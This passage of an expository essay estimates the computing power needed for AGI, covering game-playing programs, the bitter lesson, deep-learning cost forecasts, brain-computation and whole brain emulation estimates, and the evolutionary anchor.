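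DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. But Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated that the hardware for its match with Lee had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, and possibly much more. AlphaGo used that computing power to judge each position well, whereas Hsu's machine would have used it to examine more positions.

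### Neural networks and the case for raw power

Neural networks were an old idea by then. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first, wrote in 1960 that the burden on an ordinary computer soon became excessive as the number of connections grew. By the end of the 1980s researchers had backpropagation, still the standard way to train networks with many layers, and convolutional networks, a design suited to images, but their computers were too slow to use either on a large scale.

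Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, trace how this changed. Processors improved about 50,000-fold over several decades, but in 2009 deep networks were still too slow for large applications. Moving them to graphics chips sped them up 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012. That year a network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, after five to six days of training on two graphics chips. Training would have taken about six months at one thirty-fifth of that speed, and some 26,000 years on a machine 50,000 times slower still.

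AlexNet also depended on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected in the 1980s, and on some newer training techniques. But its core methods were over twenty years old, and hardware limits had kept them from working at this size.

The roboticist Hans Moravec anticipated something like this in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He argued that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and that this was a major reason for AI's disappointing progress. In his view, the shortage forced researchers to look for solutions that needed little computing, even where they had no evidence that such solutions existed. He compared this to early aviation, where weak engines made flight extremely difficult. With a strong enough engine, even a shingle will fly, and designers can refine the wings once something is in the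 air.

Moravec thought the gap could close within a decade, but it did not. Growth in computing helps a field only if somebody pays for the computers, and in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) he attributed the slow progress to advanced AI systems having been stuck at about a million instructions per second for several decades, while computers in general became far more powerful.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, disagreed with the whole argument. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could already reach it if people knew how to program them. Later successes don't settle the disagreement, because they came with both more computing power and better ideas.

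Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, turned the argument into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that use computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if the available computing were constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical project, much more computing becomes available and the general method wins. A computer-vision researcher quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026) saw this happen in early 2021, when a simple system trained with far more computation beat the designs he had spent months crafting.

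A simulation by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues illustrates why this might happen. They generated data in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors mattered. A model containing exactly those ten needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy. A flexible model with all 1,000 factors needed 1,500, or 175 if the training method favoured solutions with few factors. But a model from an expert who chose nine right factors and one wrong one stopped improving, and the flexible model overtook it once there was enough data. Correct expert knowledge therefore saves a lot of data and computing, but errors in it limit how much the system can improve.

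Chess and Go fit Sutton's rule imperfectly. Deep Blue's team put much of its effort into human chess knowledge, while Hsu's plan for Go relied on computation, but a different way of using computation succeeded instead. The rule favours methods that keep improving as computing grows, but it doesn't imply that every method that needs heavy computation will become feasible. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, also asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for the rule to apply.

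### What faster hardware did not solve

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, to survey AI to help it decide which research to fund. The council published his survey with replies by other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One of his main objections was the combinatorial explosion. According to the summary in *Lighthill report* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the running time of general algorithms grew so quickly that they were useless without detailed rules for each problem.

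The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. If a robot has 100 possible actions at every step, a plan of *n* steps has 100ⁿ variants, and a computer a million times as fast can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill's forecast was much less sound. He expected researchers to abandon, within 25 years, the work that tied the field together, such as building general-purpose robots. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* notes that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. But faster hardware alone never answered his objection. Programmers got around it with pruning, Monte Carlo search and networks that learned which options to ignore.

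The explosion remains where there is no such way around it, and chess is still unsolved. Deep Blue's databases of perfect play covered only positions with up to five pieces and some with six. Shannon estimated that there are about 10⁴³ possible positions, far fewer than 10¹²⁰. If a computer needed only 1,000 FLOP for each position, the total would be 1e46 FLOP. That would take 50 million years even at 2e38 FLOP a year, the heat limit for the present kind of chip.

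Chess, Go and neural networks are also a biased sample, because people retell the stories of methods that succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the computing-heavy methods that got a million times more computing and still failed. Enthusiasts' forecasts give some idea of what is missing. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The three successes show that a method can become practical after decades of failure, but not how often this happens.

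### The forecast that deep learning would become too expensive

In 2020 Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued that neural networks were themselves about to run into a wall. They gathered 1,058 research papers and compared the error of each model on standard tests with the computation it had used. Where a paper did not give the number of operations, they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time. They then fitted a power law:

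compute ∝ (1 / error)^*k*

Halving a network's error takes 2ᵏ times the computation, and in theory *k* is at least 4. The error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times the data. The network's size has to grow in proportion to the data, and computation is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows at least 4 × 4 = 16 times, or 2⁴. The measured values of *k* were higher. On ImageNet *k* was about 9 based on operations per pass through the network, and about 14 based on training hardware and time. At 14, halving the error takes about 16,000 times the computation. For object detection and translation *k* was around 50.

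They extrapolated to lower error rates with this law and with an alternative in which compute grows exponentially as the error falls:

| Error on ImageNet | Compute, power law | Cost, power law | Compute, exponential law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (best in 2020) | 1e23 FLOP | $1 million | 1e23 FLOP |
| 5% | 1e28 FLOP | $100 billion | 1e36 FLOP |
| 1% | 1e37 FLOP | $1e20 | 1e129 FLOP |

They called such costs prohibitive and did not expect anyone to pay them. They concluded that progress in these applications would stall without much more efficient methods. The last column shows why any extrapolation of this kind calls for caution. The two laws fit the data about equally well, but their estimates for an error of 1% differ by 92 orders of magnitude.

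The 1e28 FLOP for a 5% error on ImageNet would now cost about $14 billion, assuming H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. The largest known training run used about a twentieth as much computing. A run of 1e28 FLOP will probably be feasible before 2030, though no laboratory has a reason to do one on ImageNet.

Reducing errors also took less computing than the power law implies. Google's CoCa model reached an ImageNet error of 9.0% in 2022. With *k* at 14, going from 11.5% to 9.0% should have taken about 3e24 FLOP. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 of Google's chips, or roughly 2e23 FLOP at peak speed, less than a tenth of the predicted amount. The power law was much further off for object detection. On the test that the 2020 paper used, the best error then was 46.7%, and a network called Co-DETR reduced it to 34% in 2023. The power law would have required around 3e29 FLOP for this,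 some 600 times the largest training run known today, but Co-DETR had only a few hundred million parameters. The 5% target on ImageNet may never have meant much, because a 2021 check of the test images found that about 6% of the labels were wrong.

The paper's conditional claim, that the targets were out of reach with the methods of the time, holds up better than its tone. Later gains came partly from changed methods, such as training on images and text together. The paper's own data already showed the effect of such changes, with three years of better algorithms helping about as much as a tenfold increase in computing. But its prediction that the limits would soon constrain progress was wrong, and the largest known training run has since grown more than a thousandfold.

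### Fixed costs and exponential costs

Growth in computing made methods feasible when the computation they needed was large but fixed. Training AlexNet took a fixed number of operations, and the old methods worked once graphics chips could do them in a week. Beating Kasparov also took a fixed amount of computation, enough for a pruned search of about 12 plies with a decent evaluation, even though each further ply would have needed several times more.

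Growth in computing also makes methods feasible when the computation they need rises as a modest power of the problem's size. Thompson, Ge and Manso give the example of weather forecasting, where doubling the resolution takes about eight times the computation. Forecasters would like a one-kilometre grid with more detail at every point, which needs about 2,000 times the computation they had. The American weather agency's computing has grown 48% a year, and at that rate it would take 19 years to grow that much.

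None of these programs carried out a full exponential search. Alpha-beta pruning halved the exponent in chess, and AlphaGo's networks let it skip nearly all of the tree. Both programs also needed only to beat the best human, not to play perfectly. Protein folding followed the same pattern. By one early estimate, a moderate-sized protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, which is even larger than Shannon's number. Instead of trying every shape, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the right one from known examples, using about 1e22 FLOP by Thompson, Ge and Manso's figures.

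An astronomical estimate of the computing needed is therefore a weak argument against a route to AGI unless the goal really requires that much. If it does, and the requirement grows exponentially with the size of the problem, growth in computing can't be used to predict when the route will succeed, because success depends on finding a better algorithm. Go programmers, for example, started around 1970 but didn't have Monte Carlo tree search until 2006.

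## Copying the brain's computation

The human brain already does everything an AGI would have to do, and it runs on about 20 watts. It also does a fixed amount of computation each second, unlike a search for perfect chess, so growth in computing can make copying it more feasible. Two proposals take this approach, differing in how much of the brain's detail they copy.

Copying the brain's computation could mean building a machine that does as much useful computation as a brain, by any method. Such a machine could leave out nearly all the biology, but someone would have to find software that uses the computation well. It could also mean whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a particular brain and run a model of its parts that behaves as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) point out in *Whole Brain Emulation* that emulation does not require anyone to understand intelligence.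 It requires a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Emulation needs far more computation than the first approach, because a modeller who does not know which details matter has to keep them all.

### Counting events at synapses

Neurons communicate through short electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes each of those neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. In the simplest models this costs about one FLOP per synapse, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's running total. An estimate for the whole brain then needs three numbers:

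FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per arriving spike

The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. Carlsmith, in his summary for Open Philanthropy, assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. At one FLOP per spike, copying the brain's computation would take 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning and other complications raises the top of the range to 1e17 FLOP/s.

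The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 1999 and got 2e16 calculations per second. He multiplied 1e11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He chose 200 because he assumed a synapse needs five milliseconds to reset, so it is closer to a maximum rate than to an average. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Kurzweil's 1e14 connections would need only 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil expected brain-like computing power by 2020 and human-level AI by 2030, with the years between left for software. He was right about the hardware, since the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4e17 FLOP/s in 2020, twenty times his figure.

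Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, rather than on a count of synapses. He asked how much computing a machine would need to do the retina's job, which he took to be detecting edges and movement. The retina has about a million output cells, each signalling about ten detections a second, and a vision program needs about 100 calculations for each detection. That makes 1e9 calculations a second, which Moravec scaled up to about 1e14 for the whole brain.

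The weakest step in Moravec's method is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found that the brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's method therefore gives a range of 1e12 to 1e15 FLOP/s. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells would need roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for it, and scaling them up gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith suspects that these networks are inefficient, since image classifiers that do part of the retina's job and much else run on about 1e10 FLOP/s.

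### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how much computation would be enough to match the brain's abilities. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling, as the synapse count above does. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

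It is still unclear how complicated the process that determines whether a neuron fires is. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how currents flow through a neuron's membrane, take about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond simulated, or 1.2e6 FLOP/s per neuron and 1.2e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this more detail than necessary. The computation needed for learning is one of his largest uncertainties, though several experts thought 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike would be enough. The brain's slower chemical signals add little to the total. For example, a nerve ending may have to fire some 400 times to release a single packet of neuropeptides, which then drift to whole groups of cells.

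Some evidence supports higher estimates. One team needed a large neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and using such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 1e21 FLOP/s. If synapses change in important ways every millisecond, and not only when a spike arrives, the estimate rises to at least 1e17 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model may not need all of them. The method also overestimates the computing power of a computer chip, because simulating every transistor takes many more operations than the chip itself performs. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger.

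The functional method looks for a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith also applied it to the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much bigger the network would have to be to see as reliably as a person, and he admits that he more or less made these inputs up. If the share is 10% of the visual cortex and the network must be ten times as big, matching the brain takes 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. If the share is 1% of the primary visual cortex and the network must be 1,000 times as big, it takes 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

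Landauer's principle suggests an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit releases at least about 3e-21 joules of heat at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per bit erased, 7e21 FLOP/s is enough. The principle does not guarantee that ratio, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing anything, for instance by keeping one of the inputs of each multiplication. The physicists Carlsmith consulted doubted that the brain avoids erasing bits, since it is warm and noisy and has large components. Their argument, which depends more on the brain's hardware than on Landauer's principle, makes requirements far above 1e21 FLOP/s unlikely but does not rule them out.

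The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, estimated that the brain sends about 1e9 bytes a second over long distances and 1e11 over short ones. Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak speed of 1e14 FLOP/s, moves data faster over both distances, which suggests that the brain's computing power is no greater than the chip's. Including memory raises the estimate, because storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. A different measure, based on how quickly supercomputers search through networks, gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these figures closely and puts little weight on them.

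Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 1e21 is needed. He also gives probabilities for the narrower question of how little computation could run a model with a working counterpart for every neuron and synapse. The right-hand column compares his ranges with the computing power of the largest data centre, 1.5e21 FLOP/s.

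| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability | Models the largest data centre could run at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% | More than 150 million |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% | 1.5 million to 150 million |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% | 15,000 to 1.5 million |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% | 1 to 15,000 |
| Above 1e21 | 5% | One at most |

His median is around 1e15 FLOP/s, the peak speed of one H100. The experts he spoke to were not a representative sample, and he suspects that they leaned towards low estimates. Even if the median is too low by a factor of 1,000, a thousand H100s would be enough, and many companies own more than that. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a similar conclusion, that machines with 1e15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity, based on a comparison of narrow AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work.

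All these figures are running costs, and a later section turns the brain's speed into a training budget.

### How efficient is the brain?

Carlsmith's figures estimate how much computing would probably be enough. How much less a machine could use depends partly on how close the brain is to the best possible design, and people who think a lot about AI disagree sharply about how close it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that the brain is far from the physical limits on computing. The brain runs on 20 watts, and 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at its synapses each second, which works out to 2e-14 to 2e-12 joules per arrival. That is 7 million to 700 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Yudkowsky has used a ratio of this size to argue that physics would allow a brain to run a million times as fast without being smaller or colder. He expects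 engineers to do much better than evolution because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch.

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, thinks the brain is close to the practical limits for a machine of its kind. He objects to comparing a synapse with the erasure of one bit, because an arriving spike does something more like a low-precision multiplication. Today's digital circuits erase about 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, and allowing for this reduces the gap to a factor of between 14,000 and 1.4 million. A switch that works at the Landauer minimum would also make constant errors from thermal noise, so reliable operation takes more energy. Much of the brain's energy goes into carrying signals along its fibres, and any computer with as many connections would also have to carry signals along them.

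The physical evidence does not settle the matter. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the thermal energy of a molecule, which looks like a lot of energy for a signal that carries about one bit. The physicist David Wolpert told Carlsmith that he expects this machinery to be very far from the theoretical limits. But one spike reaches thousands of synapses, so the energy per synapse is thousands of times lower. Cannell's argument depends on how much energy the wiring must use, and nobody has derived a firm minimum for that.

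Even if the brain's cells wasted no energy, the brain could still be running a poor algorithm, and a better one might do the same work with fewer operations. Even Cannell sees room for progress here, and thinks that about 1,000 graphics chips could already run 1,000 agents sharing one brain-sized network if people knew how the brain's algorithms worked. The dispute therefore matters most for how cheap and fast machines could eventually become. If Carlsmith is roughly right, computers are already fast enough on either view.

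### The levels of emulation

An emulation has to reproduce both a brain's behaviour and the process that produces it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that is not in the diary. An emulation would recall the real memory or report that it had none.

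How much computation it takes to copy the brain's depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, lists eleven levels and gives a figure for computing speed for eight of them. At each level, they multiply the number of things to keep track of by the FLOP needed to update each one and the number of updates per second.

| Level of detail | Things to update | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Time the largest data centre needs for one second of brain activity |
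|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 100 | 1e15 | 0.7 microseconds |
| Spiking neurons | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Electrophysiology | 1e15 compartments | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e22 | 7 seconds |
| Small molecules in each compartment | 1e18 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e25 | 1.9 hours |
| Proteins as well | 1e19 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e26 | 19 hours |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e27 | 8 days |
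| Locations of complexes | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 | 21 years |
| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 | 2e14 years |

The last column assumes peak speed and ignores the time spent moving data. The factors for spiking neurons multiply to 1e19, ten times the figure Sandberg and Bostrom give, but the difference hardly matters on this scale.

More detailed simulations need more computing because they track more things, and those things change faster. A spiking model treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, and updating it every millisecond is enough. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, because the voltage can differ between branches, and calculates the currents in each compartment ten times as often. Models with still more detail must also track the concentrations of hundreds or thousands of substances in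 every compartment. Simulating single molecules takes 1e15 steps for each second of brain activity because they move so quickly.

Even emulation at the spiking level needs at least 1,000 times as much computing as Carlsmith's simple synapse count. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse 1,000 times a second, whereas Carlsmith counts work only when a spike arrives, which is at most about once a second. A program that skips idle synapses could save much of the difference. Simulating a body and a convincing virtual world would add several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which is negligible by comparison.

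According to AI Impacts (2015), the workshop's participants considered three levels most plausible, which need 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. The largest data centre could run 1,500 emulations at the first level. At the second, it could run one at about a seventh of normal speed, which would still be a major scientific achievement. At the third, one second of thought would take almost two hours. If the largest data centre's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have since 2024, it would reach 1e22 FLOP/s in about two years and 1e25 in under ten.

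Growth in computing won't make it possible to simulate every molecule in the brain. That would take 1e43 FLOP/s, more than a trillion times the heat limit for the present kind of chip, which is 2e38 FLOP a year, or about 6e30 FLOP/s. This limit would rule out emulation only if a faithful copy had to track individual molecules, which the workshop did not think likely.

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when each level would cost $1 million. For spiking neurons, they gave 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. On the same trends, the cost would have fallen to $30 million around 2013 or 2032. A thousand H100s, enough for 1e18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, cost about $30 million, and the H100 went on sale in 2022, roughly midway between those two dates.

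### Simulations so far

Neuroscientists have been running simulations as large as a human brain for two decades, if size is measured in neurons. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated one second of activity in a network of 100 billion model neurons. The simulation took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors, which is 4.3 million times slower than a real brain. If each processor performed about 5e9 FLOP/s, running the model in real time would have required around 6e17 FLOP/s, close to the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons. Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store every synapse's strength, so his program had to regenerate the network's wiring at every step.

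In 2025 researchers in Japan and the United States simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Fugaku. Their model was much more detailed than Izhikevich's, dividing each neuron into many compartments. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, or at most 1.3e19 FLOP at Fugaku's peak speed. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many, so the same model at human size would need up to 2e22 FLOP/s to run in real time. The real requirement is probably lower, because programs like this rarely get near a machine's peak speed, but the result suggests that the roadmap's estimate of 1e22 for electrophysiology was reasonable.

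Neither simulation was an emulation, because nobody had mapped the synapses of a whole brain of either species and the modellers had to fill in the wiring from general rules and statistics. The same is true of the newer simulations on large clusters of graphics chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues say approach the size of the human brain with simplified neurons.

Memory has become a tighter limit than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse model needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so it would need around 1e14 FLOP/s, well within the speed of one modern chip, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has only 0.288 terabytes. If each human neuron needed as much, a model of 1e11 neurons would need 30 to 400 H100s for the arithmetic and 5,000 to 10,000 Blackwell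 Ultras for the memory. A large data centre has enough of those chips, but they would have to exchange spikes constantly.

### Brain data and the right level of detail

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles to emulating a human brain. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues considered the lack of data more fundamental than any hardware limit.

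Something other than computing power has prevented a faithful simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Simulating every neuron with the full Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take only about 4e8 FLOP/s, less than a millionth of an H100's capacity. Models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, such as basic movement, but none scores well on every aspect of realism that Zanichelli and colleagues rated.

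A wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts, or which chemicals change its effect. Recording the neurons' activity helps, but different circuits can produce the same activity. To tell these circuits apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch how the others respond. They also need to record many neurons at once. The most complete simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm, and they are usually too slow to catch single spikes. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or around 1% of the brain. Physical constraints may prevent such recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future.

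Researchers have fully mapped adult fruit fly brains, which have about 140,000 neurons, but maps of larger brains are far from complete. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Scanning a whole human brain at this resolution would produce more than 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) of data.

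The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly, though. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $10 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI tools make far fewer errors and have cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall below $1 billion. Better AI may therefore help brain emulation more by tracing neurons in scans than by providing the computers to run the model.

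A fruit fly study gives encouraging evidence about how much detail a brain model needs. Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the fly's brain from its wiring map, with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used the simplest kind of spiking neuron and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until sugar-sensing cells drove a feeding muscle as they do in real flies. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. So for these circuits, the wiring explained most of the behavior, and a model near the low-compute end of the roadmap's table was enough.

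But the tests covered feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes. The model's neurons were silent unless stimulated, and it left out most of the chemical signals that change how circuits behave. It also could not learn, and a human emulation that could not learn would not count as AGI. No one yet knows whether adding these features would take a few more FLOP per synapse or require simulating the brain at the level of molecules, and the answer could change the computing requirement by a factor of ten million.

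Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals, then testing which details a model can do without. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre where one of their co-authors works, expects a human emulation to take a few decades.

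## Repeating evolution on computers

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Genes mutate at random, and variants that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common. Programmers imitate this with genetic algorithms, which test a population of candidate designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. With enough computing power, someone could in principle evolve an AGI this way without understanding intelligence or having the brain scans that emulation requires.

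Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that evolution's success makes human-level AI likely within this century. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments for this claim. The first is that evolution is a blind process, so a problem it solved can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The second is that fast computers could repeat evolution's search. Only the second depends on a particular amount of computing, which several people have tried to estimate.

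### Counting the computation in nervous systems

The best-known figure comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimates how much computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons:

total = animals alive at a time × FLOP/s per animal × seconds

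Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or 1.9e16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 1e16. Most animals over that period were tiny, so she uses nematodes (roundworms) as the typical case. Estimates of their number range from 1e20 to 1e22, and she takes 1e21. She assumes 1e4 FLOP/s for each worm, since *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. This gives:

1e21 × 1e4 × 1e16 = 1e41 FLOP

Including larger animals hardly changes the result. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, 7 billion people perform 7e24 FLOP/s, a little less than the nematodes' 1e25, and people have existed for only a tiny fraction of those 600 million years. The level of detail of the simulation matters more. Simulating a worm's neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes about 4e8 FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 4e45.

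Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each of the world's 1e19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, a deliberately high figure, and multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. Simulating one neuron with a simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all of them for a billion years would take 3e44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s to replay those billion years in one year, depending on the neuron model. (Their inputs give 1e34 at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 1e16. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend of steadily better chips, ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, which they concluded would not be enough. At today's fivefold annual growth, 15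 orders of magnitude would take only 21 years, but most of that growth comes from rising budgets.

Ege Erdil started from energy instead, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Earth receives about 4e24 joules a year from the sun, and the Landauer limit gives the most bits that this energy could erase. Erdil reduced that number by about 11 orders of magnitude, partly because organisms use far more energy than the limit requires and partly because most sunlight never powers living things, and got 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy efficiency of the human brain in place of the Landauer limit and got 6e40 FLOP.

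### The cost of a world to live in

All these figures leave out the environment. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animal's surroundings. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this with AlphaGo, which needed a simulated Go board as well as its neural networks. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5e11 FLOP/s, while one supercomputer built to simulate the atmosphere alone has 6e16 FLOP/s.

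If one copy of either were enough, it would add a negligible amount of computation. The atmosphere computer would add only 6e32 FLOP in 1e16 seconds. But the environment has to serve 1e21 animals at once. A commenter in the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* considered a budget of 4e24 FLOP/s, less than half of what Cotra allows for neurons. This would give every 10-by-10-metre plot of Earth's surface about 1e12 FLOP/s, as much as a good graphics card, and the commenter thought this was probably enough. But it is only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. If every worm needed 1e11 FLOP/s for its surroundings, the total would rise to 1e48 FLOP.

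Simulating the molecules would take far more computing. The blogger Meandering Moose assumed one FLOP per second for each atom and estimated a total of 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider one FLOP per second per atom much too low.

Cotra expects simulating the neurons to take most of the computation. Programs that play video games take about as much computation as the games themselves, and an environment made of text takes almost none. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that a copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence, and suggest artificial tasks that reward abstract reasoning. They may well be right, but nobody has established how simple such an environment could be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the question and made little progress. They also point out that assuming a simpler environment undermines the reason for using evolution as a guide, because the estimate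 would then depend on speculation about what might work rather than on what did work.

### What engineers could skip

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and greater intelligence often does not. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which may be a disadvantage for an animal likely to die young. Much of evolution went into other things, such as parasites and immune systems continually adapting to each other. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could select directly for problem-solving, using tests that gradually get harder, and could leave out systems such as digestion, since computers run on electricity.

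Cotra adds that populations were probably much larger than an efficient search needs, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed. Luck also strongly affected which animals survived, so selection needed many generations to favour a slightly better brain.

Machine learning already does much better than the evolutionary estimate suggests. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 1e23 FLOP. At 1e25 FLOP/s, evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second, and as much as Grok 4's training in 50 seconds. If computers learned only as efficiently as evolution, both systems should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The comparison overstates Grok 4's efficiency, though, because Grok 4 learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

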